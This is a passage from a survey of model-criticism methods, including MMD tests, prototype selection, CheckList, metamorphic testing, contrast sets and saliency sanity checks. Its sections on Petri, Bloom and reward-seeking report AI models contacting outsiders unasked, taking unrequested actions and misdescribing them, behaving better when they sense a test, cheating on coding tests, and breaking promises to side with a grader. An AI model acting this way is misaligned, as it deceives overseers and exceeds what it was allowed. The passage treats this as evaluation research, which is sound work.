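Lloyd and Ghahramani search a large family of statistics for the one that shows the biggest difference between simulated and real data, so they don't have to choose one themselves. They start with a *kernel* $k(x,y)$, which measures how similar two data points are. A common choice is $k(x,y)=\exp(-\gamma\lVert x-y\rVert^2)$, which is 1 for identical points and close to 0 for distant ones. The constant $\gamma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.

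With simulated points $x_1,\dots,x_m$ and real points $y_1,\dots,y_n$, the *witness function* at any point $x$ is its average similarity to the simulated points minus its average similarity to the real ones:

$$f(x)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m k(x,x_i)-\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n k(x,y_j).$$

It is positive where the model produces too many points and negative where it produces too few. The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) is the largest difference between the two samples' averages that any function in the family can produce, when the functions are all scaled to the same size. The function that produces it is a scaled version of $f$, and the square of the MMD is the average of $f$ over the simulated points minus its average over the real points:

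$$\text{MMD}^2=\frac1{m^2}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,x_j)-\frac2{mn}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j)+\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i,j}k(y_i,y_j).$$

Resampling estimates how large the test statistic would be if both samples came from the same distribution, which gives a p-value. The p-value indicates whether the model fits the data poorly, and the witness function locates the misfit.

Lloyd and Ghahramani first tried this on 66 measurements that Simon Newcomb made to determine the speed of light. They fitted a normal distribution, simulated 1,000 points from it and got a p-value below 0.001. The witness function was negative in the centre of the data and positive on both sides, because two outliers had made the fitted curve too wide. They then refitted the curve without the outliers. The new curve described the other 64 measurements well and the outliers very badly, but the p-value was about 0.5. With a smooth kernel, the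 test detects differences in regions with many points, and two stray points hardly affect it. Lloyd and Ghahramani don't regard this as a failure, because a test for too many kinds of difference is weak at detecting any of them. However, a hospital should not rely on this test to find a few unusual patients.

They also tested neural networks that generate handwritten digits. The digits from a restricted Boltzmann machine, an early type of generative network, looked fine to the eye, but the p-value was below 0.001 for every digit from 0 to 9. To rule out one unlucky training run, they trained 1,500 such networks and took one sample from each. The p-values were just as low, and the examples at the peaks of the witness function included a 0 produced when the network should have drawn a 7. A deeper network no longer confused the digits, but several of its over-represented examples looked "ghosted",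 with strokes that faded in and out, while the real digits it under-represented had no such fading. These networks are long obsolete, but they show that a test can find a fault that people missed when they looked through the samples.

For models that predict an output from an input, Lloyd and Ghahramani keep the real inputs, simulate the outputs, and compare the simulated pairs with the real ones. They applied this test to held-out data from 13 time series. Linear regression failed the test on 11 series, and the most elaborate of the four methods failed on four. On a series of internet traffic, the witness function suggested that the errors weren't normally distributed, and the data appeared to have a hard lower limit.

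The witness function is harder to trust when each data point consists of many numbers, because density estimates become very noisy. Lloyd and Ghahramani reduced each digit from 784 pixels to two summary numbers before testing, so their test cannot detect any difference that doesn't show up in those two numbers.

In *A Kernel Test of Goodness of Fit*, Chwialkowski, Strathmann and Gretton (2016) note that simulating from a model can also take a lot of computation, and that it isn't obvious how many simulated points are enough. Their test needs no simulated points because it compares the data with the slope of the model's log probability density, so it only works for models whose density has a known formula, at least up to a constant. *Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy* keeps the simulations but tunes the measure of similarity to make the test as likely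 as possible to detect a difference.

### Prototypes and criticisms

Researchers can also use the witness function to choose examples to show to people. *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) presents MMD-critic, which summarises a large data set with a few typical examples, called *prototypes*, and a few *criticisms*, which are examples that the prototypes represent badly. Here, the prototypes take the place of the model.

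MMD-critic picks the set $S$ of prototypes whose MMD from the whole data set is smallest. With $n$ data points, this means maximising

$$J(S)=\frac{2}{n|S|}\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{j\in S}k(x_i,x_j)-\frac1{|S|^2}\sum_{i,j\in S}k(x_i,x_j).$$

The first term rewards prototypes that resemble many data points, and the second penalises prototypes that resemble each other. Trying every possible set would take too long, so a greedy search starts with no prototypes and repeatedly adds the point that gives the highest score, until it has as many as the user asked for.

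Next come the criticisms. The witness function is now a point's average similarity to the data minus its average similarity to the prototypes, so a positive value means that the prototypes cover the region too thinly:

$$f(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n k(x,x_i)-\frac1{|S|}\sum_{j\in S}k(x,x_j).$$

From the points that are not prototypes, a second greedy search picks the set $C$ that maximises

$$\sum_{l\in C}|f(x_l)|+\log\det K_{C,C},$$

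where $K_{C,C}$ is the table of similarities among the chosen criticisms. The log-determinant keeps them diverse. For two criticisms with similarity $s$ it equals $\log(1-s^2)$, which is 0 if they have nothing in common, about $-1.7$ if $s=0.9$, and about $-6.2$ if $s=0.999$. The absolute witness values are never above 1, so the penalty all but rules out near-duplicates.

For example, ten points might lie in three tight clumps of 4, 4 and 2, far enough apart that the similarity is about 1 within a clump and 0 between clumps. The user asks for two prototypes. A first prototype scores $-0.2$ in a large clump and $-0.6$ in the small one, so the search picks a large clump. A second prototype would bring the score to 0.3 in the other large clump, 0.1 in the small clump and $-0.2$ in the same clump, so each large clump gets one prototype. Each large clump contains 40% of the data but half of the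 prototypes, so the witness there is $0.4-0.5=-0.1$. In the small clump it is $0.2-0=+0.2$. This is the largest absolute value, so the criticism comes from the clump that has no prototype.

If the user asks for a second criticism, the method skips the other point in the small clump, because that point is almost a copy of the first criticism, and picks one from a large clump, which already has a prototype. The method uses the absolute value of the witness, so it treats regions with too many prototypes like regions with too few. With three prototypes, one in each clump, the witness is about $+0.07$ in the large clumps and $-0.13$ in the small one. The first criticism again comes from the small clump, although that clump now has more than its share of the prototypes. Someone who reads every criticism as a neglected case will be misled, so they should also check the sign of the witness.

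Kim and colleagues prove that the greedy search for prototypes reaches at least 63% of the best possible score under certain strict conditions. Jitkrittum's (2017) slides on the paper, which share its title, give a version in which no two different points may have a similarity above $1/(n^3+2n^2-2n-3)$ of a point's similarity to itself, or about 1/1,200 for ten points and one billionth for a thousand. The clumps break this condition. In data that met it, every point would resemble only itself, and all the candidate criticisms would have almost the same witness value. The guarantee therefore covers few of the cases in which anyone would want to use the method, though the search may well work without it.

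On photographs of two dog breeds, MMD-critic's criticisms included a black-and-white picture, dogs in motion and dogs in costumes. A set of typical pictures could plausibly miss these. The criticisms do not directly show how a classifier treats such pictures, because MMD-critic does not use a classifier's predictions. Kim and colleagues list using a kernel that depends on the model as future work.

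### Whether the criticisms help people

Kim and colleagues ran a pilot study with four men. For each question, the participants saw six groups of animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and had to decide which group a new picture belonged to. They saw each group as prototypes, as prototypes with criticisms, as a random selection of pictures, or as a much larger set of raw images.

| What participants saw | Correct answers | Minutes per question |
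| --- | --- | --- |
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| Random selection | 55% | 1.31 |
| Raw images | 56% | 1.86 |

The 12.5-point difference in favor of criticisms could easily be chance, since the study had only four participants and the standard deviations were 20 percentage points with criticisms and 41 without. The participants were also slower with criticisms than with prototypes alone. In the reviews that NIPS published (2016), one reviewer noted that people might have done just as well with criticisms chosen at random. Another noted that the method looked like a way of finding outliers, yet the paper didn't compare it with any existing outlier-detection method.

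A larger experiment a year later did not repeat the success. In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, Stock and Cisse (2017) tested people recruited through Amazon's crowdsourcing site on pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each question showed six classes with six pictures each and asked which class a new picture belonged to. The six pictures were either all prototypes or three prototypes and three criticisms. Stock and Cisse compared MMD-critic with two methods that use the classifier. One took pictures classified with high confidence as prototypes and those classified with low confidence as criticisms. The other altered each picture in tiny steps designed to change the classifier's answer. Pictures whose predicted class was unchanged after ten steps became prototypes, and those whose predicted class changed after one step became criticisms.

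| How the pictures were chosen | Prototypes only | Prototypes and criticisms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tiny alterations | 55.02% | 57.06% |
| MMD-critic | 53.18% | 50.64% |
| Classifier's confidence | 52.44% | 49.36% |
| At random | 49.80% | |

Stock and Cisse write that adding criticisms always helps, but their own figures contradict this for two of the three methods. With MMD-critic, people did slightly worse when they saw criticisms. The gap of 2.5 points doesn't show that criticisms did harm, because each figure is uncertain by about 3.2 points and the gap is well within chance. The tiny-alterations method scored higher than MMD-critic, 57.06% against 50.64%, which is more promising but also not conclusive. About 1,600 answers, spread over seven conditions, were too few to establish differences of this size.

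Stock and Cisse did learn something about the classifier from the same method when they looked at a selection of prototypes and criticisms for the class "basketball". In the training data, 53% of basketball pictures included at least one Black person and about 55% at least one white person. Among the prototypes the figures were 78% and 44%, and among the criticisms about 20% and 90%. This suggested that the classifier associated basketball with Black people. To test this on new pictures, they collected pairs of similar photographs from the internet that differed mainly in the skin colour of the people in them. The classifier labelled every picture with a Black person as basketball and gave the others different labels. They picked the pairs by hand and show only a few, so the size of the bias is unknown.

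### Automating the choice of statistic

A statistician who suspects that counts are too variable for a Poisson model can calculate the ratio of their variance to their mean. In *CriticAL* (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024), a language model proposes such statistics. It receives a description of the data set and the code of the statistical model, but not the data or the model's predictions, and writes each statistic as a short program. A predictive check then gives each statistic a p-value. The system multiplies each p-value by the number of tests (a Bonferroni correction) and discards any statistic that is no longer significant. The language model then writes a critique in words for those that remain.

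In one experiment, the true level of radon gas in a house depended on the floor and on the uranium in the ground. Li and colleagues gave the system a model that left out the floor, and added two irrelevant columns called "county" and "soil" to the data. Of 20 proposed criticisms, five passed the filter. Four were that radon varied by floor, which was correct, and the fifth was that the model did not reproduce the range of radon levels. When Li and colleagues instead showed a language model the data and the predictions and asked for criticisms, it gave generic advice. A second language model that revised the statistical model on this advice often added the irrelevant columns too.

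They measured CriticAL's error rates on artificial data sets for which they knew whether the model was right. For example, they fitted a Poisson model to counts that were too variable for it. At every false alarm rate, CriticAL detected more of the bad models than a fixed check of the mean and variance did, and its false alarm rate stayed close to the chosen threshold. These results are encouraging but cover only a few simple types of model. CriticAL relies on posterior predictive p-values in these experiments, so in other cases it could fail to detect a poor fit for the reasons Moran and colleagues give.

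The filter can raise false alarms when it uses too few simulations. If the real value is larger than all the simulated ones, the p-value is exactly 0, and multiplying it by the number of tests leaves it at 0. With 1,000 simulations, a calibrated check of a correct model gives a p-value of 0 about once in 1,000 times. Across 24 independent statistics, the false alarm rate is about 2.4%, however strict the threshold. Running more simulations reduces this rate.

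On real data sets with models written by experts, Li and colleagues had a language model revise each model in response to CriticAL's criticisms. The revised model predicted better than the original by more than two standard errors in 82% of cases. Some of this improvement had little to do with the tests, because a critic that saw only the model's code also produced useful revisions. In a direct comparison, CriticAL's revisions predicted better by that margin in 53% of cases and the code-only critic's in 29%. CriticAL's most useful statistics often compared subgroups, for example by measuring how much radon levels vary in basements and on first floors. Not seeing the data sometimes made CriticAL's criticism worse. In one case it gave no good advice about a model that predicted negative values for a quantity that can't be negative.

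The language model was GPT-4 Turbo, which is now far out of date. A stronger model would probably propose better statistics and so detect more misfits. The false alarm rate depends much less on the language model, because the significance test filters the statistics it proposes.

*Bayesian model criticism using uniform parametrization checks* (Covington and Miller, 2025) also aims to spare the analyst from choosing a statistic, but without a language model. The method rewrites the statistical model so that every random quantity in it, including the parameters and the data, comes from its own random number between 0 and 1. If the model is correct, these numbers are exactly uniform and independent in a single draw from the posterior, so the same standard tests work for any model. A critic can look for numbers that are extreme, unevenly spread, related to each other, or related to something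 outside the model, such as the date.

Each of the hospital's ten nightly counts has a number that is roughly its percentile under the fitted Poisson distribution. The night with no admissions falls below the 2nd percentile and the night with 11 falls above the 99th, so the numbers cluster towards the two ends. The tests use all ten numbers together because one near the middle may not be informative by itself.

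The p-values from a single draw are calibrated even though the analyst holds back no data. In practice the analyst combines the p-values from many draws, and the combined value is only approximately calibrated, and only when it is below about 0.05. It can also be hard to tell which part of the model is wrong. If an analyst assumes normal errors but the real ones follow a Cauchy distribution, the extreme errors inflate the estimated spread, so the number for the spread looks suspicious too. Covington and Miller find that the largest departure usually occurs in the faulty part, but the analyst still has to correct that part and rerun the tests to be sure.

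## Searching for inputs on which a model fails

Tests of statistical fit compare whole samples, so a few unusual inputs barely affect their results. A critic can instead look for counterexamples, inputs on which the model gives a wrong output. One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a classifier always handles negation correctly, as long as the critic is right about what the output should have been. Because labelling thousands of inputs by hand is slow, much of the research on these tests concerns faster ways to tell when an output is wrong.

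### Testing one ability at a time

Software engineers often test each function of a program separately, looking only at its inputs and outputs. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, applied this practice to language models and called the result CheckList. (Three of the four had earlier developed LIME.) The tester lists the abilities that a task requires, such as knowing common words, coping with typing errors and understanding negation, and tries up to three kinds of test on each:

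- A *minimum functionality test* is a set of simple examples with known answers.
- An *invariance test* changes an input in a way that should not alter the output.
- A *directional test* changes an input in a way that should move the output in one direction, or at least not in the other.

A sentiment classifier labels text as positive, negative or neutral. To test whether it handles negation, a tester writes the template "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" and a list of words for each slot. With "didn't" and "can't say I" in the first slot, "love" and "like" in the second, and "food", "flight" and "service" in the third, the software generates 12 sentences, including "I didn't love the food". The classifier should label all 12 negative. Google's commercial classifier got 76.4% of the sentences from this template wrong.

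For an invariance test, Ribeiro and colleagues swapped place names in tweets to airlines, for example replacing Cuba with Canada. They counted a failure only if the label changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1. For a directional test, they added phrases such as "You are lame." to the tweets and counted a failure if the sentiment score rose by more than 0.1. Neither test requires anyone to label the tweets.

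They ran such tests on three commercial classifiers in November 2019, and on two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, after training them on film reviews. These are some of the failure rates:

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "The food is not poor." | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% | 7.2% |
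| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | 98.4% | 100% | 100% | 74.0% | 30.2% |
| Swapping place names | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| Adding a negative phrase | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 13.2% |

The systems are long out of date, and the published tests are a selection with high failure rates, but the results still show that ordinary testing can miss failures. BERT correctly classified 91.5% of the held-out film reviews that contained a negation, but failed most of the tests in which the negation came late in the sentence. A film review usually contains other clues to the writer's opinion, so a classifier can often classify it correctly without handling the negation.

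A failed test doesn't show why the model failed. Ribeiro and colleagues gave a question-answering model passages such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who was a doctor. The model wrongly chose the man 89.1% of the time. When they swapped the sexes, it wrongly chose the woman only 3.2% of the time. With "secretary" in place of "doctor", it wrongly chose the man 4.0% of the time and the woman 60.5% of the time. Trouble with negation alone would not produce this pattern. The model seems to have relied on a stereotype, which a tester who tried only one arrangement would have missed.

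To find out whether CheckList helps people find faults, Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people with experience in language processing two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. Six worked unaided, six received a list of abilities to test, and six received both the list and the template software.

| Average per person | Unaided | List of abilities | List and templates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
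| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Faults rated worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the gain came from the list, which suggests that the unaided testers mainly lacked ideas about what to test. The groups were small and the participants themselves rated the faults, although someone who had written no tests later gave nearly the same ratings overall. In a separate five-hour session, the Microsoft team responsible for the commercial classifier found many faults they hadn't known about, even though they had their own benchmark for negation.

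### What passes and failures are worth

The failure rates in the first table are not error rates in use. If inputs of type $k$ make up a share $w_k$ of what users send and the model fails on a fraction $r_k$ of them, its error rate in use is

$$\sum_k w_k r_k.$$

A targeted test estimates one $r_k$ but not $w_k$. Suppose one customer message in 200 ends with a negation like "but it wasn't". If a classifier fails on every such message, these failures affect only 0.5% of all messages. That error rate may be tolerable for counting complaints, but not for reading medical notes.

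Passing a test is much weaker evidence than failing one. The commercial classifiers correctly treated sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral, but Ribeiro and colleagues conclude only that these systems are "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests". In Mayo's terms, a pass is strong evidence only if the search would probably have found a failure if one existed.

If the test inputs are an independent random sample of the inputs in use, a model with failure rate $r$ has a $(1-r)^n$ chance of showing no failures in $n$ tests. This chance falls to 5% when $r$ is about $3/n$, so after 300 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%, or 10,000 errors in a million uses. Sentences from one template are far from independent, so 300 of them justify less confidence.

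### Tests that need no correct answer

Invariance and directional tests are examples of *metamorphic testing*, in which the tester specifies a relation between outputs instead of the outputs themselves. If inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ have one relation, the model's outputs should have another:

$$\mathcal R_i(x_1,x_2)\Rightarrow\mathcal R_o\bigl(f(x_1),f(x_2)\bigr).$$

Whether two questions are duplicates doesn't depend on their order. When Ribeiro and colleagues swapped the questions, BERT changed its answer in 4.4% of cases. In each of those cases, at least one of the two answers must be wrong, and the tester can know this without knowing which one.

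*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collects 191 metamorphic relations from earlier work and tries 36 of them on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2. In one test, GPT-4 had to decide whether a text implied that a man was performing. It correctly answered that the text left this open, since he could have been playing at home. After a paraphrase, it answered that he was performing.

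The outputs broke the expected relation in 18% of about 560,000 tests. The failure rate for individual relations ranged from almost 0% to 80%. It was highest for tests that swapped the two parties in a one-way relationship, which should have produced the opposite relationship.

Cho and colleagues examined 937 of these violations by hand and found that at least about 40% were false alarms. A paraphrase may alter the meaning slightly, in which case the model is right to change its answer. For free-form answers, the software used a similarity score and a threshold to determine whether two differently worded texts meant the same thing, which could also produce false alarms. Swapping the order of two questions carries neither risk, so a violation there is much stronger evidence of a real error than one that depends on a paraphrase.

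Metamorphic tests also miss consistent mistakes. A model that answered "neutral" to everything would pass every test that required the answer to stay the same. Cho and colleagues found that checking answers against human labels revealed more faults overall, but metamorphic tests caught some that the labels missed. The labels could miss faults because they covered only the original inputs, and some of the errors were on the altered ones. The main advantage of metamorphic tests is that they need no human labels, so a tester can apply the same relations to any amount of text.

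### Changing the correct answer

An invariance test can't catch a model that ignores something important. To catch one, the tester needs to change an input in a way that changes the correct answer. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) recommend that the people who build a test set make these changes by hand and keep each one as small as they can. The edited versions of an example form its *contrast set*.

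In one example, a model sees two photographs and must decide whether a sentence about them is true. The original sentence correctly says that two chow dogs are face to face in one image. The edited versions, which change the dogs to cats or two dogs to three, are false. Small edits keep most of the wording, so they also keep any accidental clues the model may have learned to use. In one well-known collection of sentence pairs, for instance, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear when the first sentence implies the second.

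Contrast sets are nearly the reverse of *adversarial examples*, which alter an input to change the model's answer but not the correct one. Gardner and colleagues also advise against looking at the model's outputs while editing, because that would fit the test to one model's quirks.

They made contrast sets for ten collections and tested a strong model of the time on each. The table's last column gives the share of sets in which the model got the original and every edited version right.

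| Task | Original examples | Edited examples | Whole sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| Sentences about two photographs | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |
| Attaching a phrase to the right word | 64.7% | 46.0% | 17.3% |

To check whether the edited examples were harder, some of the researchers took the tests themselves, on examples others had written. On film reviews, they scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited versions. Their largest drop across the four collections they tried was from 95.2% to 88.4%, on a reading task where the model's score fell from 70.5% to 55.4%.

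The figures for whole sets are low partly because the model has to get several answers right at once. If its errors on the original and edited film reviews were unrelated, it would get both right 79% of the time, close to the actual 77.8%.

The third task, in which a parser decides which word a phrase belongs to, is different. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the "with" phrase belongs to "talks". In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". Each of the 150 sets had one original and one edited sentence. The percentages correspond to 97 correct originals and 69 correct edits, but the parser got both sentences right in only 26 pairs. If its errors had been unrelated, it would have got both right in about 45. In 114 pairs it got exactly one right, as happens when it makes the same choice both times. It was mostly ignoring the end of the phrase, which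 would not have been clear from a single accuracy figure.

Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that contrast sets can reveal faults but can't show that a model has none, since nobody can write every possible edit. Writing the sets also takes skilled work, typically one to three minutes per example and about 15 minutes per example for the parsing task.

### Language models as testers

Test inputs made from templates or small edits suit models that give short answers. They are less useful for a model that holds long conversations and operates other software, because a fault may appear only after many steps. Researchers now use language models to write and run multi-step tests for such models.

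Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is an open-source tool for finding inputs on which a model fails. A researcher describes a situation to test in a short *seed instruction*. In one example, a hospital patient thinks that a doctor is poisoning them through a drip, and may be paranoid. A language model called the auditor turns the seed into a conversation with the target, the model under test. The auditor writes the target's background instructions, plays the user, and invents the results when the target uses a tool such as an email program. It can also go back to an earlier point and continue differently. Another model, the judge, extracts quotations from the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on 36 qualities, such as deception of the user. The researcher reads the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

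Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models in 2025. In some scenarios, models working for a fictional company found evidence of wrongdoing in its files and tried to report it to outsiders without asking anyone. To find out why, the researchers varied the scenarios one element at a time, much as in a contrast set. The models tried to report less often when the company's leaders were not involved or when the activity was harmless. But some still tried to report a company for dumping clean water into the ocean, although the files said it was safe. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the models were playing a part in a story. But the files also contained messages about keeping the dumping "under wraps", so the models may have been reacting to the secrecy.

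The scores depend on the auditor and the judge as well as the target. Anthropic therefore used five models in both roles, which gave 25 scores per seed for each target. GPT-5, for example, scored OpenAI's models as better behaved than the other judges did, but its scores for other companies' models were closer to theirs. When the same judge scored the same transcripts twice, the two sets of scores typically had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. These comparisons don't show whether the scores are accurate, because all five judges could make the same mistake.

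A comparison with human scores is more informative. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) present a companion tool that generates many scenarios for one chosen behaviour and reports how often the behaviour appears. They scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 possible judges. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed best with the human ranking, with a correlation of 0.86. This figure may overstate its agreement with humans, because they had refined the judge's instructions partly by looking at mistakes made by Claude models. Bloom also distinguished nine of ten models deliberately made to behave oddly from ordinary ones. However, the results could depend heavily on which model played the user. For one trait, the odd model and the ordinary one scored about six points apart on the ten-point scale with most choices of user model, but only one point apart with GPT-5.

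Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the library to 181 seeds and tested the models available in January 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best results, and both rarely deceived users. Grok 4 stood out for taking actions nobody had requested and then misdescribing them when questioned. These comparisons between models are more meaningful than the scores, because an average score depends on how many seeds give the target a chance to misbehave, a number Anthropic calls "largely arbitrary".

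A target may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in real use. Petri 2.0 uses more realistic seeds and an extra model that rejects implausible messages from the auditor. Together, these changes reduced the rate at which Claude models mentioned being in a test by a median of 47%. They also made some opportunities for misbehaviour so inconspicuous that the targets missed them, which can make a target look better than it is.

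Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) went further in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, giving the auditor instructions, tool descriptions and code from real deployments. A measure of how well the transcripts passed for real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate at which targets cheated on coding tasks did not change significantly. This is mildly reassuring about the earlier cheating results, though the transcripts were still far from realistic.

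Anthropic uses Petri to assess its own models, so outsiders have reason to want someone else in charge of it. In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri's development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*. Anthropic says the UK's AI Security Institute also uses the tool to test whether models would sabotage AI research.

### Separating two accounts of the same behaviour

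A model can behave well for different reasons. Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores the outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model trained this way might learn to do what its users and developers want, or it might learn to do whatever it expects a grader to reward, which researchers call *reward-seeking*. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both kinds of model produce the same outputs, and no ordinary test can distinguish them.

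Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues built a test in which the two predictions differ (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). Telling the model in a prompt what the grader prefers works badly, because the model may disbelieve the claim or recognise that it is being tested. They instead trained the model further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that describe what the grader and another party prefer. The documents don't show any AI system acting on these preferences, so the model can't copy the behaviour from them.

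In an early version, the documents covered only one party. This failed because a model that learned that the grader liked a coding style could infer that users liked it too. The final design therefore sets the grader $G$ against another party $D$, such as the developer. One copy of the model learns that $G$ prefers some feature $f$ and $D$ prefers its opposite, and a second copy learns the reverse. If $R$ is the rate at which a copy's outputs show the feature, the measure is

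$$R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f).$$

A positive result means that the model sides with the grader, and a negative one that it sides with the other party.

The team applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved early and late in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain editing tool, and then can't finish its task without the tool. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

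| What the documents taught | Early version | Late version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grader rewards finishing the task, OpenAI's leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, OpenAI's leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

A model that served the leadership would have broken more promises in the second row. The late version instead broke fewer, by 78 percentage points, compared with 16 for the early version. A test about falsifying reports gave a similar result. The team also used harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the late version sided with the grader more than the early one did, while behavior changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader. However, the increase was small and uncertain on two of the four main sets.

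To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the grader, one the user and one OpenAI's leadership. The measure correctly identified whom the grader and leadership models favoured on all four sets of tasks. On three of the four, however, it showed the user model slightly favouring the grader. The team blames weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader, but the measure may also be at fault. Better support comes from a model that another organisation had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one coding style, it showed a gap of 86 points in the grader's favour, up from 33 before that training.

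The late o3 version's response to the documents is hard to reconcile with a settled preference for honesty. It is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because it comes from a single training run. The documents about the grader may also have been more convincing than those about the leadership. The team argues that this could not explain a change between versions, but their argument holds only if the difference affected both versions equally. The team also had to revise the documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, so a result near zero on a new model could mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the documents didn't change what it acts on.

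## Running explanation methods on networks that have learned nothing

To test an explanation method, a critic needs a case with a known answer, not just inputs on which the model fails. An untrained network is easy to set up and provides such a case. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are still random, so it has learned nothing about birds or film reviews. It can serve as a *null model*, a comparison system known to lack what an explanation describes. The critic runs the same method on the trained network and the null model, and checks whether the results differ.

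### Scrambling the weights and the labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, used two such comparisons to test saliency maps. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, in one of three ways:

- all the weights at once
- in a cascade, starting with the layer nearest the output and working down towards the input
- one layer at a time, with the others left as they were

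After each change, the critic draws a new map for the same picture and compares it with the original map. A method that reflects what the network learned should give a different map.

In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures, so that a handwritten 3 might be labelled 7, and trained a network until it matched more than 95% of the shuffled labels. It could only do so by memorising them, and it did no better than guessing on new pictures. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same explanations as one trained on the real diagnoses, those explanations could not have shown how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

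The simplest method tested is the gradient, which measures how much a tiny change to each pixel would alter the network's output. "Gradient times input" multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies by the difference between the two. Guided backpropagation works back through the layers like the gradient but discards negative values on the way, which gives cleaner pictures. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation result by a Grad-CAM map.

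They compared maps in four ways. Two used Spearman correlation, which ranks the pixels of each map by score and measures how well the rankings agree. One of these kept the signs of the scores and the other ignored them. The third used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares maps patch by patch, and the fourth compared the directions of edges in the maps.

The gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed, no matter how many layers were randomized. When the network was trained on shuffled labels, guided backpropagation's maps did change, but they still highlighted most of the digit. Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, but the signs of the scores were scrambled.

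Some of the maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. Adebayo and colleagues explain how this can happen in a one-layer network that slides a 3×3 filter over the picture, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel depends on the filter's weights and on which of the nine nearby results were positive. In an even region this pattern is the same everywhere, so the map is flat. At an edge the pattern changes, so the edge shows up even if the filter is random. They suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks, but don't prove it.

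### Signs and black pixels

This work was first published as a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). Two of the three inventors of integrated gradients replied in *A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018). They argued that their method had appeared to fail because of how the team compared the maps.

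One problem was that the comparison ignored the signs of the scores. A stroke of an 8 may count in favour of "8" in the trained network and against it in a random one, but without the signs, the two scores look alike. When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the correlation between the trained and random networks' scores fell to zero.

The other problem was black pixels, which make up nearly 80% of a typical picture of a handwritten digit. Integrated gradients gives a score of exactly zero to any pixel that matches the blank image, whatever the network computes. Suppose two unsigned maps share a fraction $z$ of zeros and are otherwise unrelated. In a large picture, their Spearman correlation is about

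$$\rho=\frac{3z}{3z+(1-z)^2},$$

which is 0.98 for $z=0.8$. The black pixels alone could therefore produce an almost perfect correlation.

When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels but still ignored the signs, the correlation levelled off at about 0.4. They traced this to multiplying each score by its pixel's value, which gives bright pixels larger scores on average. Two sets of random numbers, each multiplied by the pixel values of the same digit image, had an average correlation of 0.424.

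The full paper by Adebayo and colleagues also reports signed correlations, which drop to zero almost as soon as the top layers are random. The scores of integrated gradients therefore pass the test, although the unsigned heatmap that many people look at does not. The remaining disagreement is about what people see. Adebayo and colleagues point out that an analyst looking at a map from a network trained on random labels could easily mistake it for a real explanation. Sundararajan and Taly agree that the pictures need more work, and suggest showing positive and negative scores separately. They also note that the scores add up to the change in the network's output, so their total shrinks towards zero as the weights become random, but the usual picture hides this by rescaling every map to the same range.

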